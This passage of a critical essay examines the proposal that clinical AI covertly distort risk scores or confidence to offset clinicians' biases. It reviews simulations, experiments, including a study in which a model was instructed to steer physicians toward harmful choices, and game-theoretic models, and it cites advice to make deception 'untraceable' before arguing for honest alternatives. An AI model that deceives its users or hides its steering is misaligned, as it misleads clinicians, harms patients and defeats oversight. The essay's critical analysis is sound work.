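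With an unbiased B, the pair succeeded 97.18% of the time. With an anchored B, the success rate averaged 77.66% and ranged from 61% to 87%, but the difference was no longer significant in the last 1,000 cases. A's signal matched its number in 87.79% of cases with the unbiased B and 79.64% with the anchored B. Swaminathan concludes that A learned to compensate for B's bias.

These results show that a partner who stops learning lowers performance for a while. But they leave open whether false signals raise performance, and by how much, because no version of the simulation required A to signal truthfully to an anchored B.

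It is also doubtful that A deceived anyone. Suppose B stopped learning when it was answering the signal "3" with 6. When A holds 4, it does well to send "3", because 4 and 6 make 10. The signal differs from A's number, but B responds as it should when A holds 4, because "3" means 4 in the code the two programs have arrived at. Swaminathan's definition of deception requires a false belief, and she defends attributing beliefs to machines by appealing to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On that view, if B believes anything, it believes that A holds 4, which is true.

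The unbiased pairs support the same conclusion. If Swaminathan's two percentages cover the same rounds, at least 9% of those rounds succeeded even though the signal did not match A's number and there was no bias to correct. The game does not reward truthfulness, and any signal works as long as B has learned the right response to it. A clinical risk score, however, has a public meaning that the clinician did not work out with the system by trial and error. When he reads 50%, he believes the system estimates a 50% risk.

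The statistics are unreliable too. Swaminathan reports an infinite odds ratio for the difference in truthful signals. Signals were truthful 87.79% of the time with the unbiased B and 79.64% of the time with the anchored B, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.84. An infinite ratio requires a zero in the table, such as one version with no false signals. The test would give her p-value, 2.21 × 10⁻⁵⁹, for two groups of 100 if every signal were truthful in one group and none were truthful in the other. She seems to have run the test on something other than the percentages she reports.

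Her thesis also models the clinician's case as a signalling game, in which an honest or deceptive AI either gives unfiltered data or makes a recommendation, and the user decides whether to consider it. She sets the payoffs according to which outcomes she considers desirable, then solves for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In her solution, the probability that the user considers a recommendation is 59/37, or about 1.59. A probability cannot exceed 1, so her solution is not an equilibrium and cannot support a claim that deception is the rational strategy.

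Her treatment example makes the best case for compensation by assumption. The clinician always undertreats, and the system knows it. The system earns 2 points if the patient gets the right treatment through compensation, loses 1 if compensation fails and earns 0 if it does not interfere. Let p be the probability that it exaggerates the symptoms, and suppose it divides the remaining probability equally between understating them and leaving them alone. Its expected reward is

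2p − (1 − p)/2 = 2.5p − 0.5

which rises with p, so the system learns to exaggerate every time. Swaminathan says that she made the reward larger than the penalty so that the system would keep trying and not settle on leaving the clinician alone.

The rewards would also favour exaggeration even if it failed 60% of the time. If exaggerating succeeds with probability q, it earns 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average, which is better than 0 whenever q is above one-third. The system would also earn nothing when an unbiased clinician, left alone, treated the patient correctly. A fairer test would reward the right treatment equally however it came about, and base the penalty for a wrong treatment on how much it harms the patient.

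### Experiments with false confidence

Experiments with people provide better evidence, although most distort an AI's confidence rather than its estimate of illness. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked online participants to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income level. Participants answered on a sliding scale, saw advice and could then revise their answer. The advice was actually the average of earlier participants' answers. The researchers used data to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to make the final answers as accurate as possible. They generally made the advice look more confident than it was, but never changed which answer it recommended.

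In a follow-up with British participants, the inflated confidence raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points compared with the original advice (8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities). Participants also revised their answers more often, which fits the idea that a more emphatic output can get the attention of someone who would otherwise ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues applied the same adjustment to everyone, so they did not have to identify individual biases, whereas a developer would have to identify the clinician's.

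However, the advice was right about 90% of the time on paintings, compared with 64% for people on their own, and 87% of the time on cities, compared with 71%. In the researchers' simulations, the benefit shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. They tested no clinicians or other experts, and did not study how people adapt over time. They acknowledge that the AI can mislead users in their experiments, and say that the method is not ready for practical use.

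Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found the opposite with a less accurate AI. They asked 126 participants to choose which of three places a city photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. When the AI stated its confidence accurately, its advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 points. When it overstated its confidence, the gain was only 7.2 points, because participants followed wrong advice more often. When it understated its confidence, the gain was 6.5 points, because they rejected more good advice. A developer who made a system sound unsure to restrain an overeager surgeon would risk making the surgeon reject more good advice.

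The two results may both be explained by inflated confidence making people follow advice more, whether it is right or wrong. This helps when the advisor is much better than they are and hurts when its mistakes are common. Li and colleagues also added the same ten points on average without studying how their participants used advice, while Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted the distortion to data on hundreds of people. For a hospital, the first finding is encouraging only if the system is clearly better than the clinician for the patients whose scores it will distort, which high accuracy over all patients does not establish.

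In Li and colleagues' experiment, only 26% of the people who saw the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the AI's miscalibration and gave them feedback on its performance. About 74% recognised the overconfidence, but they also trusted the AI's predictions less and ignored more of its good advice. The information did not significantly improve their results.

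Later work suggests that a false confidence level can also affect people's confidence in their own judgment. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants' confidence moved towards the AI's stated confidence. This improved some participants' calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) and worsened that of others, and poorer calibration went with lower accuracy in joint decisions. Some participants with higher self-confidence relied more on their own decisions. A system that states high confidence might therefore make a biased clinician more confident in his own low estimate, and so lead him to give the score less weight.

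Another approach leaves the score alone and tries to change how confident the user is. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) estimates that lowering users' self-confidence could improve team performance by 47.6%, because they would rely on the AI more appropriately. For example, people who had relied on it too little would accept more of its accurate recommendations. The estimate assumes perfect control over people's confidence, which the paper calls unrealistic. A developer using this approach with clinicians would need to know how each one will respond, just as he would with a false score.

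### What happens when clinicians get false outputs

An AI model can lead clinicians into worse decisions. In the University of Michigan study of respiratory failure, clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). An unbiased AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. If other systems had the same effects, one that misled clinicians in more than about a fifth of cases would leave them less accurate than having no system. The biased models in the study were not designed to correct clinicians' errors, so the figures do not measure whether a false output can offset a clinician's bias, but they do show how much a mistaken correction could lower accuracy.

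*Do as AI say*, an experiment on diagnostic advice, found that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, and that those with less expertise in the task were especially inclined to agree. A more recent trial tested whether training helps. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The comparison group received error-free advice, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, so the trial measures the harm of wrong advice, not the benefit of receiving advice.

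This readiness to follow advice suggests that a false score would often work. But a clinician who readily follows advice has a high reliance weight, so an accurate score may already be enough. The case for deception applies only to a clinician who resists accurate scores for one group of patients but accepts exaggerated ones.

Experienced physicians can also respond to advice in ways that a fixed weight doesn't describe. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give, and five experts had rated each possible choice beforehand. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3%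 of the time with a single AI recommendation, although the improvement was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

The physicians did better than the advice because they often adapted it. When the recommendation was poor, those who chose a treatment close to it did much better than those who chose something unrelated. When it was good, advised physicians were less likely than unaided ones to choose a similar treatment instead. A few said that the advice had made them reconsider the case. The recommendations were imperfect but honest, so the experiment did not test how physicians would handle a false one. But if a physician can recognise that a recommendation does not fit the patient and adjust it, he may also partly undo an exaggerated score. A developer who relied on the weighted average would then have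 set the correction too low, and one who increased it to compensate would mislead other physicians too much.

The largest experiment on covert steering appeared as a preprint on 7 October 2026. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make decisions about cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with serious brain conditions. Each physician worked with the same AI model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards harmful choices in one condition and correct choices in the other. The physicians did not know about the instructions.

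Over 2,485 decision points, physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time when the model steered towards correct choices and 49% of the time when it steered towards harmful ones. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Clinical experience did not clearly protect against this. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

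The experiment supports the claim that a hidden influence can change what experts decide without their noticing, but it does not show that covert steering improves their decisions. Both conditions involved covert steering, and the abstract mentions no condition in which physicians worked alone or received ordinary advice. We therefore cannot tell whether the steered physicians did better than they would have done alone or with an open recommendation of the same treatment. A supporter of compensation might infer from the 83% that an AI able to covertly steer physicians into so many bad decisions could presumably steer biased ones into good decisions, but the experiment did not select physicians for bias. Steering a physician towards a correct choice also does not require saying anything false.

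Barrit and colleagues chose the correct options by expert consensus before the physicians saw the cases. A hospital's AI system has no predetermined correct answer for a new patient. When its estimate is wrong, covert steering leads the physician to the wrong treatment, and on this evidence the physician will probably not notice.

A trial could test the claim directly by recruiting clinicians who had shown a bias in earlier written cases and randomly assigning them to work with no system, an honest score or a compensated score. It would include patients below the treatment threshold as well as above it, so that overtreatment counted against the compensated score. Suppose clinicians with the honest score chose correctly 56% of the time and compensation raised this to 61%, a gain about the size that Vodrahalli and colleagues found. Detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 1,520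 independent decisions in each group, and more if each clinician made several, because one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other. The trial would be large but feasible, and using written cases would put no patient at risk.

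## Would the benefit last, and would the clinician learn?

A trial of that kind could show that a clinician makes better decisions with a compensating system than with an honest one. Swaminathan also claims that the deception improves "the competency of both the human and the human-AI systems". This needs separate evidence, because a system could improve a clinician's decisions without making the clinician more competent, just as glasses help people read without improving their eyesight. To measure any change in competence, a researcher would have to test the clinician's judgement with the system switched off, before and after a period of compensation.

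### How a clinician could learn from false scores

Swaminathan argues that users learn from the system's suggestions and gradually make better choices. She expects this mainly of people who are unaware of their bias and want the best for those they serve. But she also writes that if such users are open to learning, the system can often work openly, and that "transparency alone is sufficient". So the clinicians most likely to learn are the ones who least need to be deceived. She later recommends compensation as a "permanent fixture", which would be unnecessary if users outgrew their biases.

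A clinician could learn from what happens to his patients. The clinician in the earlier example estimates an 18% risk when the true risk is 34%, and gives the system's score half the weight. If the screen shows 34% and tests later confirm the illness in 34 of every 100 such patients, he can see that the system was right and he was 16 points too low. If the screen shows 50%, he sees from the same results that he was 16 points too low and the system was 16 points too high, so his compromise was exactly right and he has no reason to change anything.

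A clinician who gives the score a quarter of the weight learns a worse lesson. The developer has to show him 82%, so the system's error is 48 points and his own is 16. If he compares both with the results, he will conclude that he should trust himself more. The same happens whenever he gives the score less than half the weight, because the correction is then larger than his own error.

He might also learn by habit, if seeing high scores for these patients every day raised his own initial estimate of their risk. But he would be getting used to scores of 50%, when the correct figure is 34%. If his own estimate rose to 34% and the system kept adding 16 points, his final estimate would be 42%, and he would start treating patients with a true risk of only 22%. If his own estimate rose to 50%, he would overestimate the risk by 16 points, as much as he used to underestimate it.

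Swaminathan and Danks cite research on education, games and physical therapy to support the idea that deception can help people learn. In the educational examples, a computer agent pretends to misunderstand or make a mistake, and students learn by correcting it. They benefit because they notice the error, but a clinician whose bias is being counteracted is not supposed to notice the deception. In physical therapy, a robot that gives a patient misleading feedback can get her to work harder, and the exercise strengthens her whether or not the feedback was true. A clinician who treats a patient because the screen shows 50% gets no comparable practice in judging how ill the patient is. *Do as AI say* suggests teaching clinicians about a system more directly, by letting them try it on selected test cases that show its strengths and weaknesses. That works only if they see the outputs the system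 really produces.

If the clinician has not learned, the benefit lasts only as long as the system compensates for his bias. When the system is down, he estimates 18% and sends the patient home. If he moves to a hospital whose system shows the true 34%, he arrives at 26% and still does not treat.

### When the clinician adjusts

The clinician may learn that the system inflates its scores, even if he learns nothing about his own biases. Suppose he notices that only about 34% of patients with scores of about 50% turn out to be ill, and he starts subtracting 16 points. The false score then affects him no more than the true score would have, so a system that learns from results adds another 16 points.

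| What happens | Score shown | Score after he subtracts | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is honest | 34% | 34% | 26% |
| The system adds 16 points | 50% | 50% | 34%, so he treats |
| He subtracts 16 | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| The system adds 16 more | 66% | 50% | 34%, so he treats |
| He subtracts 32 | 66% | 34% | 26% |

Two more rounds bring the score to 98%. The next would require 114%, so the system runs out of room.

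The clinician would have an 80% chance of noticing the excess once he knew the results of about 75 patients whose scores were near 50% but whose true rate was 34%. The hospital in the earlier example needed about 247 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting his bias. But he would have to keep records and compare them with the scores, which few clinicians are likely to do.

A clinician who notices only that scores run high overall may discount all of them, including the accurate ones. Suppose he underrates half of his patients by 16 points, judges the rest correctly, and averages his own estimate with the system's score. The system inflates scores by 16 points for the first group and reports the true risk for the second. The scores are then 8 points too high on average, so he subtracts 8 from each one. His final estimates are 4 points too low for both groups. With accurate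 scores, they would have been 8 points too low for the first group and correct for the second, so the deception has shifted half of the error onto patients he would have judged correctly.

Swaminathan and Danks describe a different kind of escalation, in which a system works against the goals of a user, Alice, without telling her. She keeps falling short and tries harder, the system compensates more, and eventually she realises what it is doing. This could happen with the surgeon who wants interesting operations. A clinician with an unconscious bias has no frustrated goal to pursue harder, so he would more likely start adjusting after discovering that the scores are too high.

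### When inflation still works

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows a value that the listener doesn't, and whose goals differ from the listener's. The listener then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the adviser's messages "cheap talk" because sending them doesn't directly affect either party's payoff. In equilibrium, the adviser reveals only which of several intervals the value lies in. The intervals can be narrower, and so more informative, when the two want similar things.

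*Lecture 4* of a graduate economics course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a formula for the intervals when all values are equally likely. Suppose a system always wants treatment to be 16 points more aggressive, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a fully informed clinician would choose. The formula then allows at most two messages, that the risk is below 18% or above 18%. The clinician responds to the first as if the risk were 9% and to the second as if it were 59%, the midpoints of the two intervals. He is right on average, but he can't tell a patient with a 34% risk from one with a 90% risk. There is also always an equilibrium in which the clinician ignores the messages.

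This result assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants and reasons correctly from the message. It fits the surgeon better than the clinician with an unconscious bias, who has the same goal as the system. When the sender and receiver have the same goal, an equilibrium exists in which the sender reveals everything. But the biased clinician misuses accurate information, which a perfectly rational receiver would not do.

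Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add receivers who take messages literally. They give a simple example in which the sender addresses a group and cares only about its average response. If the sender wants that average to be b points above the truth, and a share α of the receivers is credulous, it overstates the truth by

b / α

The other clinicians know the score is inflated and subtract the excess. With b = 16 and a true risk of 34%, the system shows 50% if every clinician is credulous, 66% if half are and 98% if a quarter are. If fewer than about 24% of clinicians are credulous, even a score of 100% is not high enough.

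Inflation therefore keeps working as long as some clinicians believe the scores, but it misleads those clinicians more and more. When half are credulous, they act as though the risk were 66% while the rest act on 34%. The average is 50%, the system's target, but each patient is treated by one clinician, who acts on either 66% or 34%. Kartik and colleagues find a similar excess with a single receiver who may or may not be credulous. The sender inflates the message so much that a credulous receiver goes further than the sender would like.

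Their result that sophisticated receivers can always recover the truth also requires a scale with no upper limit. When the scale has a maximum, messages are fully informative only up to a point below it. Risk scores can't exceed 100%, so inflated scores would be least informative about the sickest patients.

### The signalling game

Swaminathan and Danks also offer a formal argument that deception can survive a user who thinks strategically. They describe compensation as "provably the optimal strategy" in the signalling game from Swaminathan's thesis, the one whose solution includes a probability of 59/37. The error comes from requiring both types of AI, honest and dishonest, to be indifferent between giving unfiltered data and making a recommendation. If the user heeds data with probability x and a recommendation with probability y, their payoffs require

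honest AI: 1.5x + 0.5 = 0.7 − 0.1y

dishonest AI: 0.8x + 0.2 = 0.7 − 0.3y

The only solution is x = 1/37 and y = 59/37, but y cannot exceed 1, so the two types cannot both be indifferent. This also removes the basis for the reported result that the honest AI makes recommendations in 117 of 118 cases and the dishonest one in 44 of 59.

We can solve the game correctly with the same payoffs and the same assumption that 60% of AIs are honest. The user does best to heed unfiltered data if the chance that it comes from an honest AI is more than 1 in 21, but to heed a recommendation only if that chance is more than 2 in 3. This leaves two possible outcomes. In one, honest and dishonest AIs both give unfiltered data and the user heeds it. In the other, both make recommendations and the user ignores them. The second outcome also requires the user to believe that any AI offering unfiltered data is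 almost certainly dishonest.

A false recommendation does not change the user's decision in either outcome. The user and both types of AI also get higher payoffs when the user heeds unfiltered data, so providing it is the better choice in this game. Swaminathan chose the payoffs by hand, so this is only weak evidence for honesty. But it is no evidence for deception, and it removes the support for one concern raised in the 2024 paper, that users would come to distrust an AI that simply shows them data.

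Her other two models also cannot show whether compensation lasts, because neither the anchored program in her simulation nor the clinician in her treatment example keeps adapting to the system.

### Would he notice?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) suggests that clinicians may be slow to learn from results that contradict an AI. It reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

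In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50, and gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the first group and 37% of the second, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2.

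Their own decisions may have made the false labels look true. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. This cannot explain the results of the second experiment, where treatment made no difference. In that experiment, each physician left an average of about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of those would have recovered without the drug.

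Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the patients beyond the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so deferring to it may have been reasonable. Real clinicians have charts, colleagues and experience of the disease. But they rarely learn the result of every decision immediately, and they see many other patients in between.

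Showing clinicians how a model works may not help them notice an error. In the University of Michigan study, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Such models misled clinicians even when a heatmap of the chest X-ray showed that the model relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Similarly, hardly anyone suspected manipulation in the covert-steering experiment with 225 physicians.

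If clinicians are this slow to notice, a well-chosen false score could help patients for a long time, but a badly chosen one would harm them for just as long, for example when the developer has wrongly classified a clinician as biased. The same slowness counts against the claim about competence. If physicians do not learn from 60 immediate results that an AI's labels are wrong, they are unlikely to discover their own bias from scattered results that a false score has made harder to interpret.

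### After discovery

Swaminathan and Danks expect that users who discover the compensation may ignore the system or learn to manipulate it, as people do with recommendation algorithms. They note that more compensation in human teams is associated with less trust, but that research studied compensation that everyone could see. They argue that hidden compensation is unlikely to damage trust until someone finds it. In her thesis, Swaminathan compares the user's reaction to a "grim trigger", a strategy in repeated games where a player never cooperates again after one betrayal. She advises developers to keep deceptive elements subtle and untraceable. That would also make a mistaken correction harder to find, unless the hospital kept a separate record of the true scores.

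The evidence on lost trust is less direct. Swaminathan cites research on algorithm aversion, which found that people often stop using an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants who learned that an AI was overconfident ignored more of its good advice. *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study, found that physicians who had tried an AI decision-support system distanced themselves from it when they could no longer follow the reasons for a recommendation, and often went back to their own assessment. None of these people had learned that a system was deliberately misleading them, and that discovery could well provoke a stronger reaction.

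Even a moderate loss of trust could cancel the earlier benefit. With honest scores and a reliance weight of 0.5, the clinician misses patients with risks from 30% to just under 38%. Successful compensation prevents these misses. If he then discovers the compensation, the hospital returns to honest scores and his reliance weight falls to 0.25, he misses patients with risks from 30% to just under 42%. If he ignores the system completely, the upper end rises to just under 46%.

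The additional patients he misses are also sicker. If patients are spread evenly over these risks and the harm of not treating them rises steadily from zero at 30%, the total harm is proportional to the square of the width of the range. The harm is then 64 units a month with honest scores from the start, 144 after a partial loss of trust and 256 after a complete one. A year of successful compensation prevents 12 × 64 = 768 units of harm. The partial loss of trust adds 80 units a month, which cancels that benefit in just under 10 months. The complete loss adds 192 units a month and cancels it in four months.

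## Would honest means do as well?

Swaminathan reads the fourth condition as ruling out deceiving a clinician when an honest method would work as well. Hospitals have used several honest methods for years, and researchers have measured their effects on real patients. The evidence for compensation comes from simulations and experiments on other kinds of advice.

### Reporting a biased colleague

Swaminathan and Danks dismiss reporting by colleagues as ineffective, citing only a 2007 essay by Hoberman on how physicians think about race. That is weak support for a claim about how well reporting works. They do not discuss education or grievance procedures.

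Swaminathan and Danks also place the duty to report in "Section 4" of the American Medical Association's *Principles of Medical Ethics*. Section 4 of the 1957 version did call on the profession to protect the public from physicians "deficient in moral character or professional competence", but the 1996 and current (2001) versions put the duty in Principle II, and Principle IV now covers rights and confidentiality. The mistake does not affect their argument, but Principle II raises another problem for them because it also requires physicians to be honest in all professional interactions. A physician who helped set up a deceptive score could breach the same principle that required him to report his colleague.

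The American Medical Association says that a physician who strongly suspects a colleague is endangering patients should first tell the hospital's peer review body. If the danger is immediate, the physician should go directly to the state licensing board, and if nothing changes, to a higher authority. Whoever receives the report must evaluate it critically, keep it confidential until the matter is resolved, and make sure that someone corrects any deficiency. The process is also meant to get the colleague help.

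Many physicians do not follow the rule to report incompetent or impaired colleagues. American Medical News (2010) cites a 2007 survey of more than 1,600 physicians in which 45% said they had always reported them during the previous three years. Bias is probably harder to report than incompetence, because colleagues rarely see that a physician treats 70% of one group of patients and 58% of another.

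The developer does see it, though. Anyone with enough evidence to justify deceiving a clinician has enough to take to the peer review body, which can read the charts and ask the clinician for his reasons. This can harm innocent doctors, because screening can flag many of them and an accusation of racial bias can damage a career. But an accused doctor can defend himself, which he can't do if the AI adjusts its advice without his knowledge.

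### Telling the clinician about the pattern

A hospital can also show a clinician how his decisions compare with the guideline. The Johns Hopkins Medicine VTE Collaborative's *Annotated Bibliography* (2021) summarises a test of this in preventing venous thromboembolism (VTE), blood clots in the veins that can travel to the lungs and kill. Surgical residents received scorecards on how often they prescribed appropriate preventive treatment, and the rate rose from 89.4% to 95.4%. Once the hospital added coaching, 78% of residents prescribed correctly for every patient, compared with 45% earlier.

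The scorecards covered only general surgery patients, but the residents also improved with trauma patients, from 78.1% to 93.9%. Other staff treating trauma patients improved from 75.1% to 84.9% without scorecards, so something else was probably helping everyone. The residents still gained about 6 points more than the other staff. They improved in cases on which they had received no feedback, which is the kind of learning that Swaminathan claims compensation produces.

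Education seems to have a smaller effect. In a randomised trial from the same group, two online courses for nurses reduced the share of preventive doses that patients missed from 12.4% to 11.1%.

None of these results concerns racial bias. A resident has more reason to become defensive on learning that he undertreats Black patients than on learning that he forgets clot prevention. The figures on race would also be less reliable, since one clinician may have too few patients in each racial group. But an unreliable figure does less damage on a scorecard than in a secret correction, because the clinician can point out what the figure leaves out. Feedback is least promising for a consciously prejudiced clinician, who already knows what he is doing. He is a disciplinary problem for the hospital, and correcting his scores would leave him free to mistreat patients in ways the scores don't affect.

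### Checklists and defaults

A checklist makes a clinician answer specific questions before he relies on an overall impression. *Eliminating Healthcare Disparities Via Mandatory Clinical Decision Support* (Lau, Haider and colleagues, 2015) studied one at Johns Hopkins. Clinicians had to record each patient's risk factors for clots and any reasons to avoid blood-thinning drugs, and the software then recommended a preventive treatment. The researchers compared prescriptions from before and after the hospital introduced the tool, covering 1,942 medical and 1,599 trauma patients. The table gives the share of patients who received the appropriate prescription, as reported in the abstract.

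| Service | Black patients, before | White patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 88.0% |

If the abstract gives the figures in the order it states, the first two columns show that Black patients were more likely than white patients to receive the right prescription before the tool arrived, so the study shouldn't be cited as a cure for the undertreatment of Black patients. It is still relevant because the tool narrowed a racial gap without being given information about which group was worse off, by how much, or because of which clinicians. A developer who wants to compensate for bias needs all of this information.

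On the trauma service, the gap shrank from 13.5 points to 1 point, which fits Lau and colleagues' conclusion that the tool eliminated the disparities. On the medical service, a gap of 3.8 points remained. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), but that does not show there was no gap. The study also had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed to the results.

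A more recent study is closer to the case that Swaminathan and Danks describe. Low-dose aspirin helps prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and doctors recommend it too rarely. *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation* (Wong, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared records from before and after a hospital added a decision-support tool. Before, doctors recommended aspirin to 10.4% of Black patients and 26.5% of others. Afterwards, the figures were 82.1% and 77.6%.

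The overall rate of aspirin recommendations among eligible patients rose from 23.5% to 78.1%, although the tool prompted doctors for only 40% of them. Even if every prompt led to a recommendation, doctors must have recommended aspirin to at least 63% of the eligible patients for whom they saw no prompt. Wong and colleagues take this as a sign that the doctors learned. But the two periods were four years apart, and doctors may have changed their habits for other reasons. The study found no change in rates of high blood pressure disorders or other outcomes for mothers and babies.

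Better evidence that honest decision support can change patients' health comes from a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers assign groups of patients or clinicians, rather than individuals, to an intervention. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Universal EHRs Clinical Decision Support for Thromboprophylaxis* (2023), a tool that assessed patients' clot risk led to more preventive treatment and fewer clots, and major bleeding was rare with or without it. Roberts, Marino and colleagues surveyed 576 primary care practices for *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools and Implementation of Aspirin* (2023). At practices that used decision-support tools, they found only small, statistically insignificant racial gaps in heart disease prevention. This evidence is weaker because practices that adopt such tools may be better run in other ways.

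A default goes further than a checklist by preselecting the recommended treatment, which the clinician can still change. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support with Mandatory versus Voluntary Venous Thromboembolism Risk* (Bahl, Moote and colleagues, 2024) followed 223,405 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals over eight years. The hospitals began with a voluntary checklist, then made it mandatory and added an opt-out default. Use of the recommended treatment rose by 10.6 percentage points, and the odds of a clot were 14% lower. When a new records system forced the hospitals to make the checklist voluntary again, use of the recommended treatment fell by 11.2 points.

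This evidence for making checklists mandatory is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. Clinicians completed the checklist for 91.5% of patients both before and after that last change, so skipped checklists cannot explain the fall, some of which the new records system may have caused. And when the hospitals made the checklist mandatory again a year later, the rate of recommended treatment hardly changed.

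The Michigan study also shows how a biased clinician could defeat a checklist. The risk level that clinicians recorded matched the one Bahl and colleagues calculated from hospital data in only 46% to 56% of patients, and when the two differed, the clinicians' was usually too low. A clinician who underestimates Black patients' risk could do so in each box of the checklist. Software can prevent some of this by filling in the boxes from the patient's record, but it may lack some data, such as how much a patient moves around.

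### Reasons and second readers

All of these tools leave the clinician free to decline the recommended treatment, and the case for compensation is strongest when he keeps declining it for one group. A hospital can require him to give a reason each time, which makes him reconsider the decision and leaves a record for others to review. Reviewers might find, for example, that he wrote "too frail" for a patient who walked in unaided, or cited side effects for Black patients but not for equally ill white ones.

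The clinician's reasons would also help the developer, because they could show that he disagrees with the system on defensible grounds and not out of bias. A secret adjustment produces no such information. The main weakness of asking for reasons is that a busy clinician can type "clinical judgement" every time, so somebody has to read what he writes.

Extra steps also take time. Van Berkel, de Jong and colleagues note in *The Challenge of Bias Mitigation in Clinical AI Decision Support* that most known ways of reducing bias slow people down, which cancels the efficiency that decision support is supposed to bring. They cite a study in which ophthalmologists were substantially concerned about the efficiency of three such methods. They also describe an experiment in which users had to either wait thirty seconds for the AI's recommendation or ask for it. This reduced reliance on the AI, which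 is useful when people trust it too much. A clinician who already discounts good scores might do worse with the same delay, so his pause should come after he has rejected the score.

A second reader is another clinician who assesses the patient independently. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) notes that second readers improve radiologists' accuracy, but that US hospitals have not widely adopted them because they double the cost of diagnosis. A hospital can save most of that cost by using a second reader only when the system recommends treatment and the clinician declines it. If a clinician sees 200 patients a month and declines treatment for 15 of the 40 for whom the system recommends it, the second reader assesses 15 patients instead of 200.

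How much a second reader helps depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. If the first clinician wrongly leaves 40% of Black patients untreated and an independent second reader would miss 20% of those, 8% remain untreated. If the second reader shares the first one's assumptions, the figure could be close to 40%. The second reader should therefore see the chart without the first clinician's opinion and, where possible, without the patient's race.

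### A better score, or advice only where it helps

If patients in one group receive worse care because the available measures describe them badly, a developer can improve the estimate itself. Grote and Keeling defend "affirmative algorithms", which are trained on diverse data and are more accurate for disadvantaged groups than for others. Such an algorithm is unfair by the usual statistical standards because its error rates differ between groups. Grote and Keeling reply that patients can complain of unfairness only if the final decision is unfair, and that a clinician's judgement can make up for the algorithm's lower accuracy for the other groups.

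An affirmative algorithm deceives nobody, since each score is the system's real estimate. Grote and Keeling's argument is about fairness to patients, so it can't be used to defend compensation on the grounds that only the final decision matters. A final decision can be fair to the patient even though the developer lied to the clinician. An affirmative algorithm doesn't help the clinician in the main example, who already sees an accurate score of 34% and discounts it.

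Grote and Keeling's ideal of dividing the work between clinician and algorithm is more useful for him. They want each clinical task to go to whichever produces the best results, counting patients' satisfaction and fairness between groups as well as patients' health. A hospital could openly let the system grade severity and leave the clinician to examine the patient, discuss the options and look for reasons against treatment. This takes the judgement of severity away from him, but with his knowledge.

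Wolczynski and colleagues developed TeamRules, a system that decides case by case whether to advise an expert. The expert first makes his own decision and states how confident he is. TeamRules then gives advice only if it predicts that the benefit will be worth the expert's time. It learns from data how often this expert is right in different kinds of cases and how readily he accepts advice that contradicts him. Its advice takes the form of readable rules and includes its level of confidence.

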